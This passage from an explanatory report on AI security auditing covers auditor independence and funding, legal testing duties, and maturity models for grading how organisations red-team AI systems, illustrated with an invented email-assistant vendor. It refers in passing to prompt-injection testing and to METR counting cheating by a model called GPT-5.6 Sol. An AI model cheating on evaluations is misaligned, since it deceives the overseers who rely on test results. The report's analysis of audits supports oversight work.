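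Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust an auditor with a company's secrets. These cryptographic certificates let the company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but they still need too much computation for practical use on large models.

### Where the new evaluator agreements fit

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 went further, coming close to level 2 in duration and access. But it covered only the pace of AI research, and level 2 requires a broader review of the company's practices. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether METR repeated any of Anthropic's own tests or checked that the models it studied matched the ones in use.

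The employee-like access that six METR staff received in October resembles the access that embedded auditors would have at level 3, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. At that level, however, the auditors could examine anything they chose, and someone other than the company would have to fund them.

OpenAI's four embedded assessors are harder to place on the scale. Each works within an agreed scope, so one might be testing a single model for deception while another examines safeguards across the company. An outsider can't tell whether an assessment is level 1 or level 2 without knowing its scope, how long it will last and which internal records the assessor can see.

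The accord may make more difference at the other signatories. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, Meta and xAI had been inconsistent about outside assessment, and Google DeepMind had published less about its arrangements than OpenAI and Anthropic had.

### Who pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and may look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues agree with the common rule that an auditor's payment must not depend on the result, but consider it insufficient because the auditor may still want to be hired again the next year.

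Financial auditors therefore limit how much they depend on any one client. Their rules often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. An AI auditor could easily exceed both limits. If it worked only for the accord's six signatories and earned the same from each, every client would provide about 17 per cent of its income. It would then need other clients, or the rules would have to be looser for AI.

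Insurers could pay instead, and they are good candidates because they lose money if an audit understates the risk. A regulator could also run a common fund, or an industry body could collect a levy from all developers. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which method works best and did not choose one, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. An auditor who hopes to join the company soon has a reason to be lenient, and one who recently left it may be judging their own work. Strict rules would exclude many of the few qualified people, so recent employees might do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor from elsewhere. The lead auditor should own no shares in the company.

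Consulting creates a similar conflict. A firm that designed the email assistant's injection filter shouldn't also audit that filter, because a bad result would embarrass the firm as well as the vendor. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and other paid services.

Some of these rules already appear in AEF-1, the first standard for evaluations of advanced AI. It was developed by the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their payment can't depend on the findings. They should also be free to choose their own methods. The standard covers disclosure of the evaluator's identity, the evaluation's scope, and any limits on access and publication. Such disclosures would reveal much of what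 is unknown about OpenAI's assessors. They wouldn't guarantee a good audit, since an evaluator can disclose its limits accurately and still have had only a week and very little access.

### Checking the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the accountants who audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, a non-profit that would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. The government would approve its standards, but the non-profit could pay more than government salaries to attract experts. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to stop either industry from controlling it.

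The overseer could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. This would reveal results that depend on one auditor's choices, such as how METR counted cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such a body would probably need a new law, and the accord doesn't provide for one. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could produce useful technical rules, but the companies under audit would write them.

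An overseer could also help protect auditors. A small firm might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if it fears being sued by a company whose shares fall after a bad report. Other testers may have to break a provider's terms of use, such as by opening false accounts to test whether the provider detects them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited legal "safe harbour" for people who follow good practice, but warn against making it so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

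### What a supplier's certificate attests

The email assistant's vendor is unlikely to pay for a $1 million audit of the company that supplies its language model, and is more likely to ask for a certificate.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on the controls a service company uses to protect its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually several months. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks and corrects problems. An accredited body audits the organisation and issues the certificate.

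Both provide evidence that controls exist and that people follow them, but neither shows that a model resists attack. Suppose one of the supplier's controls is to test every new model for prompt injection before release. The auditor asks for the test records from the past six months, finds one for each release and reports no exceptions, because the control operated as intended. But if the supplier used only well-known attacks, the model could still fail against new ones, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in CAISI's test.

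Certificates are still useful for ordinary security. A SOC 2 auditor may find that former employees can still log in to the servers that hold the weights, which red-teaming through an API would not reveal. Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security audits as mature and widely used, and assessments of AI-specific dangers, such as theft of weights and adversarial attacks, as far less developed. They want the lead AI auditor to see the findings of both, so that a danger such as poisoned training data isn't missed by both. The vendor could do the same on a small scale by asking for the certificate, the latest red-team report and the list of attacks the testers used.

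### Legal duties to test

The EU's AI Act is stricter about testing than the accord. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

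The Act lets developers do this testing themselves. But according to Brundage and colleagues, those who sign its voluntary code of practice must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, unless they cannot find any. That exception matters while evaluators are scarce. Signing makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Meta was among the developers that had not signed as of January, but it has since promised an outside audit under the accord.

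The Act imposes separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems must resist attacks including data poisoning and adversarial examples. The original deadline was August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they protect unreleased weights and use outside assessors. It does not require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing rules of this kind contain few substantive standards and generally require only that a company have a policy.

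However, a developer must follow the framework it has published, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If one of the accord's signatories promised in its framework to have an outsider audit its controls every year, a missed audit could lead to a fine, whereas breaking the same promise in the accord carries no penalty.

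## Maturity models: scoring how an organisation evaluates security

A maturity model is a scale for grading an organisation's practices, usually from improvised to systematic and adaptive. It grades the practices themselves because a company can follow its published safety framework perfectly even if the framework is poor. The AI Assurance Levels differ in that they grade an audit. The email assistant's vendor might be scored on whether trained staff attack every release, whether a written policy requires them to, and whether anyone acts on the results.

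### From software contractors to NIST's tiers

Companies have used maturity models to manage technology since the 1980s. The best-known early example is the Software Capability Maturity Model, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed to help the US Department of Defense judge software contractors. The department had to choose a contractor before there was any software to test, but an assessor could examine how the contractor planned, tested and corrected its work. The CMMI Institute, which maintains the model's successor, launched a version for AI in 2026. IT Brief UK reports that it adds AI guidance to all 31 of the institute's practice areas and comes with formal appraisals.

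NIST uses a similar scale of four "implementation tiers" for cybersecurity and privacy. The right-hand column applies them to the email vendor's red-teaming.

| Tier | Risk management at this tier | The email vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 1, partial | Ad hoc and often reactive | An engineer tries a few injections after a customer complains |
| 2, risk informed | Happens, but informally and irregularly | The team attacks big releases if it has time |
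| 3, repeatable | Follows company-wide policies that staff carry out and review | A written policy requires a test before every release |
| 4, adaptive | Changes as threats and products change | New attacks enter the test within days, and failures lead to changes in the filter |

NIST advises each organisation to pick a tier that it can afford and that reduces its risk to an acceptable level. This doesn't have to be the top tier.

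The AI Risk Management Framework has no such tiers. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) aims to fill this gap. It cites an earlier study in which 76 per cent of large companies had made commitments on AI ethics, hired staff for it or spoken publicly about it in 2022, but only 2 per cent reported keeping a log of AI incidents.

Microsoft and Salesforce had published maturity models for AI ethics, but these assume that every company develops in the same order. Microsoft's, for example, puts support from senior management at the last stage. In a small company, the founder often starts the work, so this support comes first. Dotan and colleagues score each practice separately and don't prescribe an order.

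### A questionnaire built on the NIST framework

Their questionnaire covers nine topics. The paper says it has 60 statements, but the appendix lists only 59. Each statement describes something the company does and could prove, such as documenting a system's limitations, rather than a vague claim like "Our AI systems are fair." Evaluators can score every statement or only the nine topics, and they skip statements that don't apply yet. For example, they don't score monitoring after release for a system that is still being designed.

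Statement 4(i) covers MEASURE 2.7. To score well on it, a company must regularly evaluate and document its AI system's security and resilience issues. The statement condenses NIST's ten suggested actions into one line, though other parts of the questionnaire cover some related work, such as tracking incidents and checking whether the company's measurements are effective.

Statement 7(f) concerns whether the system's security and resilience meet the company's own standards. This is closer to a test of results, but the company chooses the standard. A vendor that aims to stop half of all known injections can meet its target and still sell a product that is easy to attack.

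An evaluator rates each statement low, medium or high on three metrics:

- **Coverage** is how much of what NIST recommends the company does. A company that measures security but not fairness has lower coverage of the risk measurement topic than one that measures both.
- **Robustness** combines six ideals drawn from NIST's tiers. The work should be regular, systematic, adequately funded and able to adapt, trained people should do it, and all the main parts of the business should take part, including senior management.
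- **Input diversity** is how wide a range of people contribute, inside and outside the company. It isn't in NIST's tiers, but Dotan and colleagues added it because AI systems affect many people who have no part in building them.

Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1; 4 or 5 points give 2; 6 or 7 give 3; 8 give 4; and 9 give the top score of 5.

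Suppose the email vendor red-teams every release and tests whether the assistant recovers, so its coverage is high. It has a written policy but no trained team, so its robustness is medium. It consults no outsiders, so its input diversity is low. These ratings add up to 6 points, which gives a score of 3 on statement 4(i). The table shows how changes would affect the score.

| Change | Coverage | Robustness | Input diversity | Points | Score |
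|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | Medium | Low | 6 | 3 |
| Builds a trained team | High | High | Low | 7 | 3 |
| Consults a few customers | High | Medium | Medium | 7 | 3 |
| Does both | High | High | Medium | 8 | 4 |
| Consults widely but trains nobody | High | Medium | High | 8 | 4 |
| Builds the team and consults widely | High | High | High | 9 | 5 |
| Stops testing minor releases | Medium | Medium | Low | 5 | 2 |

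Building a trained team would probably improve the assistant's security the most, but that alone leaves the score at 3, whereas wide consultation alone raises it to 4. Outsiders can help, since customers may know which mailboxes matter most and independent red-teamers may find new attacks. But for security, the metric for contributors' skill seems more important than the one for their variety, and the formula weights them equally.

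A score of 3 also gives little information by itself, because 13 of the 27 possible combinations of ratings produce it. A company that is middling at everything can score 3, and so can one that has excellent tests but never talks to anyone outside it.

### Evidence and averages

Evaluators have to give evidence and reasons for every score. The email vendor's evaluator might cite the policy, the test report for each release and a staff list with no security specialists. Evaluators should also distinguish a lack of evidence for a practice from evidence that the company doesn't follow it. Dotan and colleagues consider the explanation more useful than the number, because it shows the company what to change and lets others question the judgment.

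The evaluator can then average the scores for each of NIST's four functions or for each property, such as privacy or security. A company that scores well on "govern" but badly on the other three functions may be writing policies that nobody carries out.

The choice matters a great deal for security. About 14 of the statements belong to the "measure" function. If a company scores 4 on 13 of them and 1 on statement 4(i), its average is still 3.8, so a reader would hardly notice that it has never properly tested its security. If it also scores 2 on statement 7(f), its security average across those two statements is 1.5. Evaluators can only calculate the security average if they have scored the individual statements, so a quick assessment of the nine topics can't reveal the problem.

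### OpenAI and Duolingo

Dotan and colleagues demonstrate the method by scoring the topic of risk measurement using only two public documents from 2023. These are OpenAI's 1,200-word account of its approach to AI safety and Duolingo's 18-page standards for its English test.

| | OpenAI | Duolingo |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low: only performance and privacy, out of the risks NIST lists | High: all but environmental impact and third-party issues |
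| Robustness | Low: almost no detail about the process | Medium: detailed goals and procedures, but little proof that staff follow them |
| Input diversity | Low: a brief mention of learning from users | Low: no direct consultation of test takers or universities |
| Score | 1 | 3 |

Duolingo's ratings are the same as the invented vendor's. The difference between the two companies looks large, but the example scores what they wrote, not what they did. In December 2023, OpenAI published a 27-page document on catastrophic risks that described much more rigorous plans, but only for that kind of risk. Dotan and colleagues mention the document but didn't count it towards the score. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes little would score badly by this method. An evaluator inside the company could avoid the problem by looking at internal records.

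IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, published the model in July 2024 as *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance*.

### Three models for AI security

Dotan and colleagues' model covers everything from bias to environmental impact. Three more recent models concentrate more on security.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), known for its lists of common software flaws, released its AI Maturity Assessment in August 2025. The assessment adapts OWASP's older software security model. Its eight domains include "verification", which covers security testing, and "operations", which covers incidents. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* describes three levels, from ad hoc awareness to fully integrated processes that the organisation keeps improving.

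According to SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI*, an organisation reaches a level in OWASP's model only if it answers "yes" to every question for that level and the levels below it. If the email vendor meets every requirement for levels 1 and 2 except one from level 1, it stays at level 0. A plus sign shows partial progress beyond a completed level, but "1+" could mean that the vendor has met one of the requirements for level 2 or all but one. Assessors rely mainly on interviews and documents in the lightweight version, and in the detailed version they also check that the work is done.

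The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, takes a looser approach. Its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) has five levels and twelve categories, such as application security, monitoring and incident response. The first level is the starting point, and each category has one to three indicators for every level above it. An organisation that meets an indicator is probably at or near the indicator's level, and it may replace an indicator with one that suits it better. The Alliance describes the levels as qualitative, not as a precise score, and suggests starting with a 30-minute self-assessment.

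The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, published the most numerical of the three models. The model's three pillars are "Protect" (the security of the organisation's AI systems), "Utilize" (the use of AI for cyber defence) and "Govern" (policy and oversight). *SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook* (Cochran, 2026) sets out five stages and scores every answer from 0 to 5. An answer without documentary evidence cannot score above 2.

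SANS also offers a 15-question online test, SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026). Question 4 is about red-teaming:

| Score | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | No tests specific to AI |
| 2 | Includes AI in ordinary penetration tests, but not in depth |
| 3 | Simulates basic attacks and matches its defences to a public catalogue of attack techniques |
| 4 | Has a dedicated AI red team and runs automated attacks whenever the software changes |
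| 5 | Tests continuously and detects new techniques automatically |

Question 14 does the same for incidents. To score 4, an organisation must track how long it takes to detect and resolve them, but the question sets no maximum time.

The three bodies also disagree about what belongs in a maturity score. SANS has a separate pillar for the use of AI in cyber defence, while the Alliance deliberately excludes it.

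### Averaging and capping

SANS first takes a weighted average of the pillars, with default weights of 35 per cent for Protect, 35 per cent for Govern and 30 per cent for Utilize. It then caps the overall stage at one above the Govern pillar and at one above the lowest pillar. The second cap makes the first redundant, because the lowest pillar can never be higher than Govern.

These invented companies show the effect:

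| Company | Protect | Utilize | Govern | Weighted average | Highest stage after caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Slightly uneven | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Weak oversight | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Weak protection | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Little use of AI for defence | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.8 | 2 |

Averaging alone ranks the company that barely protects its AI above the one with even scores. Capping reverses the order, which makes sense for security because attackers look for the weakest point. For example, an excellent injection filter doesn't make up for a login that gives access to every mailbox.

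Capping also changes what a company has to do to raise its overall stage. If the company with weak oversight raises its Govern score from 1 to 2, its average rises only from 3.6 to 3.95, but its cap rises from stage 2 to stage 3. Until it does this, improving other pillars cannot raise its overall stage. This is a useful incentive, but reporting only the final stage can hide real progress.

One drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that a company that protects and governs its AI very well can't get past stage 2 if it makes little use of AI to hunt for attackers. Making little use of AI for this may be a missed opportunity, but it doesn't make the email assistant easier to break into. A buyer should ask for the Protect score as well as the overall stage.

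The caps also apply only between pillars, not within them. If the Protect score is the average of its five answers, a company that scores 5 on four of them and 0 on red-teaming gets a 4. With 4s in the other two pillars, it would reach stage 4 without having red-teamed its AI. OWASP's all-or-nothing rule would be more likely to reveal such a gap.

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) goes further than SANS and uses the lowest score as the result. It rates four points to assess how well NIST's framework translates into practice, including clear responsibility and a connection to someone with authority. It treats all four as necessary, so strength in one can't compensate for failure in another.

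Simple averages remain common in surveys. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) scores each practice from 0 to 100 and averages the scores. For technical and operational measures, it asked organisations only about risks they had already called relevant to their use of AI. An organisation that didn't recognise prompt injection as a risk would therefore lose no points for having no defence against it.

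### Scoring the process and not the result

None of these models measures how often attacks succeed. A vendor could earn a 4 on SANS's red-teaming question with a dedicated team and automated attacks, even if those attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Like a SOC 2 report, the score shows only that the company carries out its tests.

Dotan and colleagues deliberately left out results, following NIST, which also focuses on process. They argue that ideas such as fairness depend so much on context that organisations should decide for themselves how to measure them. They accept that this allows "ethics washing", in which a company appears responsible without reducing any harm.

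Their argument is reasonable for fairness, because people disagree about what a fair outcome is, but it is much weaker for security. Hardly anyone would dispute that the email assistant has failed if it sends ten invoices to a stranger, and testers can count how often this happens under a stated threat model.

A better argument for scoring the process is that a test result soon goes out of date, while a good process makes it more likely that the vendor will test the next version and notice when a new attack works. The Cloud Security Alliance uses its maturity model to describe what a security programme needs, and offers a separate catalogue of controls for assessing whether a particular AI project is secure.

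*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades one released version of an AI agent, rather than the company behind it, on eight levels from 0 to 7 "stripes". It rates 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent treats outside text as data rather than instructions, and separately grades the evidence for each one. From weakest to strongest, the kinds of evidence are documentation, code, tests by the developer, and tests by someone independent of both the developer and the assessor. An agent can't get more than two stripes until its safety behaviours have worked in actual runs.

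The result applies only to the version assessed and lapses with the next release. This solves a problem that company-wide scores don't address, but each release needs a new assessment. A successful demonstration also doesn't prove that a system can resist a determined attacker, so even seven stripes wouldn't replace adaptive red-teaming.

### Disagreement between evaluators

Dotan and colleagues expect "vast variations" in how evaluators use their guidelines. Evaluators may disagree about what counts as evidence or what rating it justifies.

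Evaluators could easily score the invented email vendor differently. The paper defines coverage for whole topics, so an evaluator who scores only statement 4(i) has to decide what coverage means there. One might rate coverage high because the vendor tests every release. Another might go through NIST's ten suggested actions, find that the vendor never checks its suppliers, and rate coverage medium, which would lower the score from 3 to 2. If evaluators can differ by one step on each of the three metrics, the same vendor could score anywhere from 2 to 4.

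The paper defends subjectivity as "a feature, not a bug". The scores are meant to communicate a judgment and the reasons for it, and a company can learn from two evaluators who disagree if both explain why. This helps a company that wants to improve, but not a buyer comparing a vendor that scored 3 with one that scored 4, because the difference may come from the evaluators.

Evidence on how much evaluators disagree is scarce. At a follow-up event in 2024, 180 people tried out Dotan and colleagues' model and submitted 54 evaluations, which the organisers used to improve it. All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Governance Maturity Model* (2024) summarises the event but gives no figure for how closely the evaluators agreed. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) used a panel to score AI products from 1 to 10 and recommends measuring agreement,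 but its researchers couldn't measure it because they hadn't kept the individual scores.

Naik and colleagues found that none of the maturity, readiness and governance models for AI agents they examined reported agreement on its own levels. They then measured it for theirs, using language models as judges on 30 publicly available agents:

| Second assessment | Same level as before |
|---|---|
| Same evidence | 27 of 30 (90%) |
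| Different selection of evidence | 11 of 22 (50%) |

The first result is weaker than it looks because 17 of the 18 agents that received a definite level got one stripe, and judges agree more easily when nearly everything gets the same grade. The judges also came from one family of models, so they may share biases, and their agreement doesn't show that human experts would agree with them.

The second result is more worrying, even though the sample is small (the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 72 per cent). Only the files that the judges saw had changed; the agents were the same. In most company assessments, the company has a large say in which documents the evaluator sees. It could therefore influence its level without changing its security, and an honest company could get a poor level by handing over the wrong documents.

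### Scores as targets

Companies may also try to raise their score without improving security. Dotan and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. The email vendor could skip training, invite 20 customers to an annual webinar and describe the webinar as wide consultation. A busy evaluator might then raise the score from 3 to 4, though a strict one would object.

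They offer two replies. The first is that companies can game direct measures of harm too, which is true, as vendors show when they test their filters on well-known attacks. The second is that companies are under less pressure to comply because the model rests on a voluntary framework. This holds only while outsiders don't care about the score, because the pressure returns once a contract depends on it. All Tech Is Human suggests that investors, buyers and consumers could use the model to make decisions about companies, and the CMMI Institute's appraisals are meant for organisations that need to demonstrate their progress formally.

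Requiring evidence makes maturity scores harder to game. SANS Institute (2026) argues that a 30-person company with a documented stage 2 is more secure than a large enterprise that claims stage 3 without proof. This is a sensible rule for deciding whom to believe, but SANS accepts a document, a policy or a metric as evidence, and a policy document is easy to write. The rule can also be unfair to small companies. One startup told Dotan and colleagues that it worried about this because it did the work but hadn't turned it into written policies.

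Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) criticises reliance on companies' own accounts. It cites survey data in which 90 per cent of organisations claimed to know where they were using AI, while 59 per cent confirmed or suspected that staff were using it without approval. Cycode has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for finding such uses, but the contradiction is a good reason to ask for an inventory of AI uses before believing a score.

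Cycode also complains that by the time a maturity model reaches a company's steering committee, level 5 has usually become the goal. The Cloud Security Alliance advises most organisations against aiming for level 5 in most categories, because the last step is often expensive and reduces risk only slightly. For many enterprises it recommends levels 3 to 4 in the basic categories, and higher levels only where their use of AI calls for them.

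Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that OWASP published its newest maturity model in June 2026 to help organisations close the gap between the agents they run and the governance those agents need. Cycode describes the model as a grid of nine kinds of AI use and five levels of governance, so it does not place organisations on a single scale. For some kinds of use, OWASP advises against deployment below governance level 3. An email assistant that only summarises messages might then be acceptable at a company where one that also sends them would not be. This seems a better use of levels than encouraging every company to aim for the highest one, because a company can respond to a poor result by giving the agent less power.

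### Whether higher scores mean fewer incidents

No published study appears to have tested whether organisations with higher AI maturity scores have fewer security incidents. Naik and colleagues warn against using their own levels to predict incidents, because no evidence supports it. The closest result they mention is for CLEAR, which scores agents on cost, speed, reliability and other qualities. When 15 people in charge of deploying agents judged whether agents were ready, their opinions correlated more strongly with CLEAR's combined score (0.83) than with accuracy alone (0.41). The comparison did not include records of what happened afterwards.

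Such a study would be hard to do well, because mature organisations are better at finding incidents. Suppose an immature company suffers 20 incidents in a year but notices and reports only four, while a mature one suffers ten and reports eight. A researcher who compared the reports would conclude that maturity doubles the number of incidents, when in this example it halves them. To avoid this, researchers could score many companies in advance, then stage the same harmless attack on each and count how often it succeeds.
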